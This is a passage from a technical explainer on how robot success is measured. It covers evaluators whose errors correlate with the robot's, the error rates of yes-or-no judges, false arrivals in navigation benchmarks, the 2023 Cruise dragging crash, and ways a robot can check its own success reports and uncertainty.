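When the robot and the evaluator share an error, c is negative. For example, if the map places the goal 8 cm too far east, the robot stops 8 cm east of the true goal. An evaluator that uses the same map measures an offset of zero, so its error is 8 cm to the west. This error exactly cancels the robot's offset, so c is −1 and the evaluator records a score of 100%.

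An evaluator that shares only part of the robot's error lies in between. At c = −0.5 the factor 2(1 + c) equals 1, so the measured variance equals the true variance and the evaluator records a success rate of 86.5%. This rate is correct because the evaluator's mistakes cancel out. It passes true failures in 9.9% of trials and rejects true successes in another 9.9%.

| Evaluator | Measured success rate | Share of verdicts that are wrong | Balanced accuracy |
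|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 86.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Independent error (c = 0) | 63.2% | 31% | 0.71 |
| Partly shared error (c = −0.5) | 86.5% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Reads the robot's map (c = −1) | 100% | 14% | 0.50 |

The robot always reports success, so the measured success rate is also the rate at which the evaluator agrees with it. Agreement is highest for the evaluator that reads the robot's map, which passes every trial and so gives no information about which ones failed. It also has the fewest wrong verdicts of the three inexact evaluators, but only because most trials succeed. The evaluator with independent error reports the lowest success rate but is the best of the three at telling successes from failures. Agreement between a robot and its evaluator is therefore evidence that either is accurate only if there is reason to think their errors are independent.

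Getting the rate right isn't enough for every purpose. The evaluator with c = −0.5 would be a poor choice for discarding failed recordings before training, because 73% of the recordings it rejected would be true successes.

Errors can also add instead of cancelling. At c = +0.5, the measured rate drops to 48.7%. This happens, for instance, if the evaluator's camera exaggerates every miss by half and has some noise of its own.

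Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much real evaluators share errors with each other, though not with the robot. For each pair of their 13 vision-language judges, they divided the number of trials that both judged wrongly by the number that at least one judged wrongly. The average was 0.28, and they concluded that the judges mostly fail on different trials.

The two best judges were each wrong on about a quarter of the trials. If their errors had been independent, the overlap between them would have been roughly 0.14, but it was 0.27. When Navasardyan and colleagues let the three strongest judges vote, the majority reached 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. Three independent judges of that quality would have reached about 0.82. The largest overlap in errors, also 0.82, was between two judges that answer "failure" to almost anything. Their balanced accuracies were 0.51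 and 0.59, close to guessing.

### A judge who answers yes or no

A person or vision-language model judging a recording doesn't give a distance, so the calculation has to start from how often the judge is wrong, which two rates describe. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of true successes that the judge records as successes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of true failures recorded as successes.

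If a policy truly succeeds in a share p of trials, the judge passes TPR × p of all trials correctly and FPR × (1 − p) by mistake. Adding these up gives

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same formula for medical tests, where p is the share of people who have a disease. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.36:

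| True success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 29% | 47% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | 63% |
| 80% | 72% | 7% | 79% |

This judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the same as the best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested, although the split between its two kinds of error is invented.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to comparisons:

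measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

The measured score rises in a straight line with the true success rate, from 36% for a robot that always fails to 90% for one that never fails. The line's slope is 0.54, so the measured difference between any two policies is 54% of the true difference. The 60 points between the weakest and strongest policies in the table become 32. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proposes checking this slope, known as Youden's J, before trusting any comparison that relies on a judge. Youden's J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so even a balanced accuracy of 0.77 leaves only about half of each true difference.

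Smaller differences are harder to detect. If the random variation between trials stays about the same, confirming a given true difference takes about 3.4 times as many trials (1/0.54²) as with a perfect judge. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the slope is zero and no number of trials will reveal the difference.

The measured success rate is too high for weak policies and too low for strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true success rate at which the judge's errors cancel, which in this notation is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). In their example, with an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.9, this rate is 75%. For the judge above it is 78%, where the judge passes failures in about 8% of trials and rejects successes in about another 8%.

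Testing the judge only on a policy near the crossing point would suggest that its scores need no correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports this pattern for judges of language models. In one pairing of judge and model, where the errors happened to match the true rate, confidence intervals around the raw score contained the true rate almost every time, but in several other pairings they never did.

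*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same line to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured one. A warehouse that needs a robot to succeed 90% of the time should require a measured rate of 84.6% from the judge above. Requiring 91% would exclude even a perfect robot, except on lucky runs. Converting a measured rate back to the true one requires good estimates of both error rates.

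Measurements in *DreamTrue* (2026) follow such a line fairly well. The evaluation used world models, which are networks that generate a video of what would happen if a robot carried out given commands. People then marked the outcome in each video. Across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, the best-fitting line for a baseline world model was

measured rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

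The formula implies that about 9% of failures became successes and almost no successes became failures. The excess was largest for weak policies, because the baseline's videos often showed a failed grasp succeeding. Individual results scattered widely around the fitted line. The baseline's average error per combination was 12.9 points, more than the line's offset can explain. Some of this scatter may be chance, since each combination had only ten command sequences on average, but the error rates probably also varied between combinations.

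### When the ranking reverses

As long as a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every policy, and the TPR is higher, a better policy gets a higher score on average. Differences shrink but keep their direction. If the error rates depend on the policy, the order can reverse:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62% |
| Policy B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% |

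Policy A is 10 points better but scores 8 points lower. Running more trials will only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

The judge can be the same person or model in both rows. Suppose policy A fails by dropping the object on the floor, which anyone can see, and policy B fails by letting go of it a few millimetres short of its slot. The judge then misses more of B's failures because they are harder to see. An FPR of 0.5 is plausible. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), one benchmark's vision-language observer passed 61 of 101 failed runs. The same survey warns that, as a policy improves, a growing share of its remaining failures can be ones the judge cannot see. If so, the FPR rises during training, and part of the measured improvement isn't real.

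An evaluator's error rates can depend on the policy even when the evaluator is a plain measuring instrument. As a yes-or-no judge of the warehouse robot, the tracker with the 10 cm error has a TPR of 0.69 and an FPR of 0.27. With the same tracker, the TPR rises to 0.80 for a robot whose own error is 5 cm instead of 10. That robot nearly always stops well inside the limit, where the tracker's noise is less likely to put the measured position outside it.

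The formula for a yes-or-no judge is always arithmetically correct if the TPR and FPR are the judge's actual rates on the trials that make up the score. It fails when someone measures the rates on one policy and applies them to another. A researcher who applied policy A's error rates to B would expect B to score 55%, and would probably attribute its measured 70% to B being a better policy. The formula also assumes that each trial is either a success or a failure, which is doubtful for a task such as folding a shirt unless the success condition specifies how neat the fold has to be.

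Fiedler found a reversal in real data, with language models instead of robots. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but two other language models, acting as judges, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges' TPR − FPR was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's.

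The biology judges were poor enough that a small check against the known answers would have revealed the problem. The mathematics results are more worrying. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The judges' quality was moderate for both models, and the difference in TPR − FPR between them was small enough to be chance. Yet the judges scored Gemma lower by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

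## What happens when a robot acts on a false belief about where it is or what happened?

The calculations above assumed a size for the robot's position error. In simulated navigation, researchers can measure how realistic errors affect the success rate, because the simulator tracks the robot's true position without error.

The usual test is *point-goal navigation*. The robot starts in a building it has never seen and receives a target as coordinates relative to its starting point, for example 6 m ahead and 3 m to the left. It has a camera but no map. At each step it moves forward 25 cm, turns by a fixed angle or calls "stop", which ends the trial. In the first version described here, the robot succeeds only if it calls stop within 0.2 m of the target, so it fails if it drives over the target and keeps going. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) still treats the task as a controlled baseline,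 because the goal is simple to specify and complex language can't affect the result.

A robot that calls stop in the wrong place makes a false success, which the simulator records as a failure.

Early versions of the task made this error almost impossible, because the simulator gave the robot its exact position at every step. The robot only had to stop when the remaining distance reached zero. According to *OctoNav* (2025), the Habitat Challenge, an annual navigation competition, dropped this perfect sensor in 2020 because such precise positioning is generally unavailable indoors.

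### Close to the goal but not at it

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, measured how much the perfect sensor had improved performance. They built a robot that estimates its own motion by *visual odometry*. A network compares two consecutive depth images and estimates how far the robot moved and turned between them. The software adds up these estimates to track where the goal is relative to the robot, so errors in the estimates accumulate as drift.

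Researchers ran 994 trials in 14 scanned buildings that the robot had not seen in training. In one set of trials, a command to move 25 cm moved the robot exactly 25 cm unless it hit something. In the other, the simulator added motion errors modelled on a real robot, the LoCoBot, and the researchers retrained the robots to cope with them.

| Motion | Position available to the robot | Success rate | SoftSPL | Average final distance from goal |
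|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | True position | 94.8% | 0.865 | 0.39 m |
| Exact | Own estimate | 53.5% | 0.813 | 0.96 m |
| Noisy | True position | 92.4% | 0.671 | 0.27 m |
| Noisy | Own estimate | 6.0% | 0.576 | 1.84 m |

Noisy motion lowered the success rate by about 2 points when the robot had its true position, but by more than 47 points when it relied on its own estimate. A robot that has its true position can correct for a bad step on the next one, while a robot that misjudges the step carries the error to the end of the trial.

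SoftSPL is a variant of an older measure, *success weighted by path length* (SPL). For N trials, let S be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l the length of the shortest route to the goal, and p the length of the route the robot took. Then

SPL = (1/N) Σ S × l / max(p, l).

A failure scores zero, and a success scores less the longer the detour. SoftSPL replaces S with the share of the distance that the robot covered. If d₀ is the distance to the goal at the start and d is the distance at the end, both measured along the shortest walkable route, then

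SoftSPL = (1/N) Σ (1 − d/d₀) × l / max(p, l).

Suppose the goal is 10 m away. Robot A follows the shortest route and stops 1 m short, which gives it an SPL of 0 and a SoftSPL of 0.9. Robot B wanders for 16 m and stops on the goal, so it scores 0.625 on both measures. SoftSPL gives A credit for navigating well, while SPL does not. But SoftSPL ranks A above B, although only B reached the goal.

In the trials with exact motion, using its own position estimate lowered the robot's success rate by 41 percentage points but its SoftSPL by only 0.05. A robot with no position input succeeded in 9.9% of trials but had a SoftSPL of 0.726. It usually covered most of the distance to the goal, although its success rate alone would suggest that it could hardly navigate.

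The same miss lowers SoftSPL less on a longer route. Stopping 1 m short lowers the score by 0.5 if the goal was 2 m away but only by 0.05 if it was 20 m away. A robot that has to plug itself into a charger would fail completely in either case.

Datta and colleagues attribute the lost successes to *premature stopping*, in which the robot stops because its estimated position is at the goal when its true position is not. Their example is a robot that stops right at the edge of the 0.2 m circle, but the averages in the table suggest that most failures were not that close. Since every success ended within 0.2 m, the failures of the robot using its own estimate must have ended about 2 m from the goal on average, with or without motion noise. A few very bad trials could account for much of that average, but a slightly larger circle would probably not have turned many of the other failures into successes.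 With the true position and exact motion, the few failures ended at least 3.8 m away on average, which looks more like getting lost or stuck than misjudging the arrival.

The same experiments contain a reversal like the one between robots A and B. The researchers also tested a conventional system that builds a map, locates itself with the program ORB-SLAM2 and plans a path. Under noisy motion, it succeeded in 70.0% of trials, compared with 6.0% for the learned robot, but its SoftSPL was only 0.301, compared with 0.576. Their average final distances from the goal were nearly equal, at 1.75 m and 1.84 m, because the conventional system mostly stopped at the goal and otherwise ended more than 5 m away.

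Datta and colleagues attribute the robot's combination of high success and low SPL to its planner, which makes a random move about one step in ten, and not to its localization. The planner explains the long routes, but random moves alone would hardly make a robot stop within 20 cm of a goal 70% of the time, so its position estimates were probably better too.

### Replacing one part with the truth

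In *diagnosis by substitution*, a researcher replaces one component's output with the correct answer, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the score rises. Replacing a robot's own position estimate with the true position is one example.

The 41-point difference in the trials with exact motion reflects more than premature stopping. The robot with the true position also had it during training, so the two robots may have learned different policies. Even with identical policies, the true position would help throughout the trip, not only in deciding when to stop. A robot that places the goal 2 m too far left may turn into the wrong room long before it has to decide whether it has arrived.

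Researchers can isolate the stopping decision by having the simulator make only that decision. Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* for a related task, finding an object such as a chair and stopping within 1 m of it. The robot received its exact position throughout. Its false beliefs were about whether it had found the object and whether it was close enough.

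They ran four versions on 795 of their harder trials. In the version they call OracleStop, the simulator stops the robot once it comes within the required distance. In another, the robot still chooses where to go, but the simulator supplies the shortest path there. The success rates were:

| | Robot decides when to stop | Simulator decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finds its own path | 32.7% | 50.8% |
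| Simulator supplies the path | 50.4% | 80.5% |

Correcting only the robot's stopping adds 18.1 points to the success rate, and correcting only its paths adds 17.7. Correcting both adds 47.8, so correcting the stopping adds about 30 points when the paths are already correct. The effect of bad stopping has no single value because some trials fail for both reasons. If neither correction ever turns a success into a failure, at least 12% of the trials needed both. A team that tried only one correction would underestimate how much the other could contribute.

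OracleStop also credits robots that come near the object by accident. If the robot passes within 1 m of a chair on its way to search another room, the simulator stops it and records a success. A better stopping rule could therefore add at most these 18 points without changing the routes. A real rule would add less, since the robot would have to recognise the chair from camera images.

### How far better odometry has closed the difference

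In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) trained one point-goal navigation policy with the robot's true position, froze it, and then replaced the true position with estimates from different odometry networks. Because the policy stayed the same, any change in the score came from the position estimate. The robot had noisy cameras and motion, and it had to stop within 0.36 m of the goal, a looser limit than the earlier 0.2 m.

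| Position available to the robot | Success rate | SoftSPL | Average final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual odometry | 64.0% | 0.726 | 0.58 m |
| Best visual odometry | 96.0% | 0.764 | 0.20 m |
| True position | 99.8% | 0.770 | 0.16 m |

With the true position, the robot hardly ever failed despite the noise in its cameras and wheels, which is strong evidence that position error was the main obstacle in these buildings. The best odometry network removed most of that error. It was larger than the basic network, was trained on ten times as many image pairs, and took the robot's last command as an extra input. The researchers also trained it on mirrored and time-reversed pairs, and averaged its estimates over such versions of each pair during the trial. Success rose by 32 points while SoftSPL rose by less than 0.04, so a researcher who looked only at SoftSPL would have missed most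 of the improvement.

The improvement did not carry over well to new surroundings. When Partsey and colleagues moved the robot to Matterport3D, a different collection of scanned buildings, success fell to 94.4% with the true position and to 79.4% with visual odometry. The gap between the two grew from about 4 points to 15. A substitution result therefore applies to the buildings used in the test, and a robot whose odometry is nearly perfect there can stop in the wrong place in other buildings.

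The software also ran on a physical LoCoBot without being adapted. In nine trials, the robot covered 92% of the distance on average and succeeded once. It avoided obstacles well, and the hardest part seemed to be stopping close enough to the goal. Nine trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern matches the 2020 simulations, in which the robot got most of the way and then stopped in the wrong place.

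### Wrong arrivals in recent systems

*Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes noise-free navigation as a task that researchers saturated very quickly. In much recent work, robots must reach places or objects that they have to recognise, so a robot can wrongly report that it has arrived even if it knows its own position.

In outdoor trials with physical robots, *VISTA* (2026) compared a new navigation network with two older ones, ViNT and NoMaD. The older networks strayed from the reference route and wrongly predicted that they had reached the goal. The paper attributes this to their image-processing networks, which couldn't tell apart places with few distinctive features. Better image features improved route-following but did not stop the false arrivals. Only the new network, which also receives a record of its own recent movements in real units of distance, identified the goal correctly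 every time. This makes sense because two stretches of corridor can look identical but lie at different distances from the start. The evidence is thin, though, and the office test, for example, had only five trials.

In *AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot wrongly reported that it had arrived, even with perfect odometry. The robot uses a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to interpret camera images and choose movements. It succeeded in 44 of 60 simulated trials. Thirteen of the 16 failures ended when the time budget ran out. In the other three, all on a task to find the chair beside a table, the robot reported arriving when it was 1.83 m from the chair, outside the 1.6 m limit.

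The robot had no depth sensor or laser scanner, so it had to judge distance from ordinary images. It could claim arrival once the target was visible and centred in the image, even if the robot was still too far away. A second program reviews the planner's decisions, and the success rate was 73% with it, compared with 52% for the planner alone. But that program runs only after a blocked movement, a failed movement or a lack of progress. A claim of arrival goes to the scorer without review, which seems odd because it is the one decision that can't be undone.

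Zhang's team also ran 30 trials on a four-legged robot in a real room, and it succeeded in 21. Two of the nine failures were false arrivals, in which the robot was asked to find the larger of two bins and went to a water bucket instead. The others were four timeouts, two collisions and a failure of the program that monitors the camera. False arrivals made up about a fifth of the failures in both settings. A better distance estimate would have corrected the trials in which the robot stopped short of the chair, but not the bucket trials, because there the robot went to the wrong object.

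A second check on arrival can be simple. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) stores the target object as a set of points in space. When the policy calls stop, the software calculates where those points should appear in the current view and compares them with the depth camera's readings. If it can confirm fewer than 5% of the points in view, it replaces the stop with a step forward. This should catch a robot that has stopped behind a wall, but it can't catch one that has stored the wrong object. If the robot stored a water bucket by mistake, the bucket's points would pass the test.

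### The Cruise collision

A false belief can also lead a robot to take a harmful action. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, then struck her.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains that the car was designed to pull out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where it was after others, depending on factors such as the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In this case the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", meaning one from the side, so it ordered the car to pull over while the pedestrian was underneath it.

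The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from its technical review:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies the pedestrian for the last time. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
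| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because of the slipping wheel, not because the software had recognised that somebody was trapped. Without the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

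The software diagnosed the impact partly from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body blocked much of the laser scanners' view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car was wrong about three things: its own position, the pedestrian's location and the part of the car that hit her.

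Cruise changed the collision software and stated in the recall report that the car would have stayed still with the update. This suggests that the misclassification was enough to cause the second movement, although the evidence is the company's own account. Correcting the misclassification would not have prevented the first impact.

Koopman argues that moving so soon was also a mistake. The car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff could look at the scene. It also had recent data showing that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Given that data, he thinks the car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before moving again. His argument is persuasive because no collision classifier will always be right, and a short wait would have given people a chance to catch the classifier's error.

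The people assessing the crash that night also started with a false account of it. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains the findings of the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response. At 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Their longest video lasted 14 seconds and did not show the car moving again. A contractor at the scene had photographed evidence of the dragging, but the investigators found that the staff didn't know about the photographs. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director who had examined technical data from the remote-assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

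## Can a robot's own report of success be trusted?

After a robot arm tries to grasp a 5 cm cube, it can check the result in several ways. The simplest is to read the distance between the gripper's fingers. If they stopped 5 cm apart, something is between them, and if they closed completely, the grasp missed. A force sensor in the wrist can register the cube's weight once the arm lifts it. The robot can also take a picture at the end to check whether the cube is in the right place. Some robots add a learned confidence score. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a learned model that uses the robot's current sensor input to predict how wrong its perception software is likely to be.

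Each check covers only part of the success condition. Finger distance and weight can show that the robot is holding something, but not that it picked up the right object or put it in the right place. A picture can show where the cube is, unless the arm blocks the view. The accuracy of a learned score is limited by the quality of its training data.

A robot's report of its own success can become a training label. According to Bedi, success labels in collections of robot demonstrations usually come from the robot's own success detector or from a script that checks the end of the recording. A robot can also use its report to decide whether to retry, and researchers could publish the robot's own count of successes as its success rate.

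### Catching false successes in recordings

Bedi's simulated test also measured whether other software could catch a robot's false reports of success. A scripted controller moved ALOHA, a two-armed robot, through two tasks: transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. To cause real failures, Bedi varied the friction and the object's starting position and angle (by 1.5 cm and 15° for the transfer, and 0.5 cm and 5° for the insertion). The robot reported success whenever its joint data passed a deliberately simple check, and Bedi kept 500 trials per task that passed.

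One detector used 39 statistics about the speeds of the twelve arm joints. The other used only the object's position and size in the final camera image. Bedi tested both on 150 trials per task that were not in the training data.

| | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes that were false | 47.6% | 31.8% |
| False successes caught from joint data | 97% | 65% |
| False successes caught from the image | 99% | 94% |
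| True successes wrongly rejected, joint data | 2.5% | 18.6% |
| True successes wrongly rejected, image | 1.3% | 1.0% |

On peg insertion, the choice of detector makes a large difference to someone cleaning a training set. The percentages work out to 48 false successes among the 150 test trials. Discarding every trial that the joint detector rejects leaves 100 trials, 17 of them false, and throws away 19 good ones. Using the image detector instead leaves 104 trials, 3 of them false, and throws away one good one.

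Joint data worked well for the cube because the failures changed the load on the arm, which changed how the joints moved. Bedi describes the cube failures as ordinary execution failures that a loose check had mislabelled. A peg that ends up beside its socket affects the arm's motion much less. Adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference.

The false-success rates of 47.6% and 31.8% depend on the disturbances Bedi chose and on the simple check, so they don't apply to robots in general. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed. The scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path changed whenever the peg moved. This gave the joint detector a signal that another policy might not provide.

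Bedi's main reservation is that the joint signals may be too small for real sensors to detect. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, one speed measure averaged 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference of 0.001 is about one standard deviation, but only because the simulator has no sensor noise. If noise added a standard deviation of 0.01 to that average, the difference would shrink to a tenth of a standard deviation. Bedi therefore treats the 97% and 65% as upper bounds. In the next 100 steps, the difference was larger, at 0.0073, or nearly 4% of the average, which a real sensor might detect. But Bedi did not rerun the test with noise, so it's unclear how much of the signal would still be detectable.

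The image detection task was also easy, since the detector found the object by its colour in a clean computer-generated picture. Still, Bedi concludes that catching such failures generally requires looking at the object as well as the arm, which seems right for tasks like peg insertion.

### What a wrong check costs a robot that can retry

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a language model directs a robot by choosing skills such as driving to a table or picking up a bottle. After every manipulation, a separate vision-language model checks the outcome, and the result determines what the robot does next. The checking model receives the current camera images and a description of how the scene should look if the skill worked, but not the language model's reasoning or claims of success. It labels the outcome "success",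 "failure" or "still in progress" and gives a reason for each failure, for example that the robot stopped too far from the bottle.

Wang and colleagues calculate how much such a judge can help. Suppose an attempt at a step truly succeeds with probability p, the judge is right with probability α, and the robot can make up to k attempts. The robot retries whenever the judge reports a failure, which happens with probability

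r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α.

The first term covers true successes that the judge rejects, and the second covers failures that it catches. For the step to succeed on attempt j, the judge must have called for a retry after each of the j − 1 earlier attempts. The robot must then succeed and the judge must accept the result. This has probability r^(j−1) × pα, and adding it up over all k attempts gives

chance that the step succeeds = pα × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

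With p = 0.8 and α = 0.93, each attempt ends in one of four ways:

| True outcome | Judge's verdict | Probability | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 74.4% | Moves on |
| Success | Failure | 5.6% | Repeats a finished step |
| Failure | Failure | 18.6% | Tries again |
| Failure | Success | 1.4% | Moves on with the step undone |

The retry probability r is therefore 24.2%, and with up to five attempts the step succeeds 98.1% of the time. A task with five such steps succeeds with probability 0.981⁵ = 0.91. Without a judge, the robot gets one attempt at each step, so the task succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33.

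A false success does more harm than a false failure. After a false success, the robot moves on without the retry it needed, and the task fails. A false failure makes the robot repeat a step it had already finished, which wastes time but, in this formula, does no lasting harm. About 1.9% of steps still fail with the judge, almost all because of false successes. Only about 0.1% of steps fail because the robot runs out of attempts, so allowing more attempts would hardly help.

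In Thea, a false success also corrupts the robot's record of its surroundings. When the judge confirms a pickup, the software marks the robot as holding the object and deletes the object's old location. If the gripper is empty, the robot may go to its destination without the object, and its record no longer shows where the object is.

The accuracy of 0.93 comes from a test on 90 moments in recordings from three robots. Thirty followed a completed action, 30 came partway through one, and 30 followed a failure. The judge was right on 84 of the 90. All six errors were false successes, on 2 of the failures and 4 of the unfinished actions.

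The figure of 0.91 is calculated, and it is less certain than it looks. Using the judge's separate results on successes and failures instead of a single accuracy gives 0.92. But the judge was tested on only 30 failures, and a 95% confidence interval for the share of failures it passes extends to about 22%. At that rate, the five-step task would succeed with probability 0.76.

The formula also leaves out the judge's errors on unfinished actions. Some of the policies that Thea uses don't signal when they are done, so the judge checks them repeatedly while they run. If the judge wrongly reports success 13% of the time at each of three independent checks, it will cut short about 35% of attempts.

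Another assumption, that every retry has the same chance of success, is optimistic. If one object in five is too slippery for the gripper, retrying will never work on those objects, and each retry gives the judge another chance to pass a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues consider the assumption conservative, because the robot can use the reason the judge gives to adjust its next attempt.

The physical trials support the general idea. Thea had the highest success rate of the systems compared at all three levels of difficulty, and its lead grew as the tasks became longer and more complex. Each system had 15 to 20 trials at each level, and the systems differed in several ways, so the results can't show how much of the lead was due to the judge.

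The judge is an outside evaluator if "the robot" means only the policy that moves the arm, but for a customer who buys the whole system, the judge's verdict is the robot's self-report. The judge is independent of the language model's reasoning, but it relies on the robot's own cameras, so something that hides the bottle from the robot can hide it from the judge too. Wang and colleagues based their reported success rates on human annotators' judgments of recorded trials, not on the judge's verdicts.

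### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot can also try to estimate how reliable it is without anyone checking its work. *Introspective Evaluation of Perception Performance for Parameter Tuning without Ground Truth* (Hu and Kantor, 2017) does this using the robot's *posterior*, its belief after taking its sensor data into account. If the posterior is accurate, it shows how large the robot's errors are likely to be.

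In simulated and physical tests with an indoor ground robot, the method ranked perception settings much as a ground-truth system did. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Automatic Perception System Parameter Tuning On Site without Expert Supervision* (2017), tuned the laser and camera odometry of a physical robot. The resulting odometry errors were competitive with those from methods that used ground truth.

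A wrong model can produce a wrong posterior. Suppose the software assumes that the wheels slip by 1%, but they slip by 10% on a wet floor. The posterior can stay narrow while the true error grows, so the robot's estimate of its own error will be much too small. A ranking of settings can still be correct if the robot underestimates the error of every setting by the same factor. It may be wrong if the settings include the assumed sensor noise. Lowering that number narrows the posterior without making the robot more accurate, so a method based only on the posterior's width would rank the lower value as better.

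*Assumption-alignment tracking* addresses this by checking the model's assumptions directly. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger within a time limit. They listed the assumptions built into the robot's software, such as that the camera image is clear, the wheels drive straight and obstacles stay put. For almost every assumption, they wrote a small program that repeatedly checks whether it still holds.

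The robot predicts its finishing time by first calculating how long the trip would take under normal conditions. It then finds the 15 most similar moments from past runs, based on which assumptions were failing and how much progress it had made. If those runs took twice as long as normal, it doubles its estimate. The spread of the 15 predictions gives a probability of arriving in time.

Gautam and colleagues used runs from two mazes as the robot's past experience and tested the robot in two others. From early in the trip, the predicted chance of success was lower on average in runs that later failed. Across the four mazes, the correlation between the rate of detected violations and completion time ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

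Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, then changed the conditions in the middle of a task. When they added camera noise of a kind that the robot had experienced before, its predicted chance of success fell quickly. Other changes exposed three weaknesses:

- The robot's past experience may not cover the problem. When the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles, the checks detected violations. But the robot had only experienced milder damage, so it continued for some time to predict that it would arrive.
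- A check may not work. A person moved a block every time a physical robot arm reached for it, and the program that should have noticed the moving block did not. The predictor that relied only on assumption checks kept forecasting success. A predictor that also tracked progress recognised the problem after 30 to 40 seconds.
- Nobody may have written the right check. In another maze, the robot began hitting walls at about step 29, but no assumption check covered collisions. The predictor based only on those checks didn't react until step 36.

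Gautam and colleagues did not test whether the overhead camera was where the software expected it to be, because this was too difficult. A displaced camera can shift every position the robot calculates, much like the knocked ceiling camera in the warehouse. The method also took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the software that drove the robot.

A robot can also reassess its confidence when it observes something unexpected. In Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, a simulated delivery robot predicts what it will see at each step. If an observation is too improbable, the robot simulates the rest of the task again from its current position and updates its confidence. Suppose it expects two craters nearby but sees four, and its model gives the outcomes less likely than four a combined probability of 2%. That is below the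 5% threshold, so the robot reassesses and may choose another destination.

When obstacles moved during the task, this robot made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. But the robot's model used exactly the same rules of motion as the simulated world, so the experiment tested how the robot handled an outdated map, not wrong physics. A robot whose model had the physics wrong might notice that something unexpected had happened, but it would then recalculate its confidence with the same wrong model.

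### Does the claimed uncertainty match the errors?

If a robot reports its position "give or take 1 cm", someone with a reference measurement can check both parts of that claim. The standard check is the *normalized estimation error squared* (NEES). Along a single line, it is

NEES = (estimate − true position)² / claimed variance.

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is a robot's squared error divided by the variance it reports. If the errors average zero and the reported variance is correct, the NEES averages 1. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) gives an example of two robots that are each wrong by 2 cm. One reports a standard deviation of 2 cm, which gives a NEES of 1, and the other reports 2 mm, which gives 100. Both have the same root-mean-square error, so an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

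In three dimensions, the formula becomes eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where e is the error and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which contains the claimed variances and describes how errors in different directions vary together. The average should then be 3.

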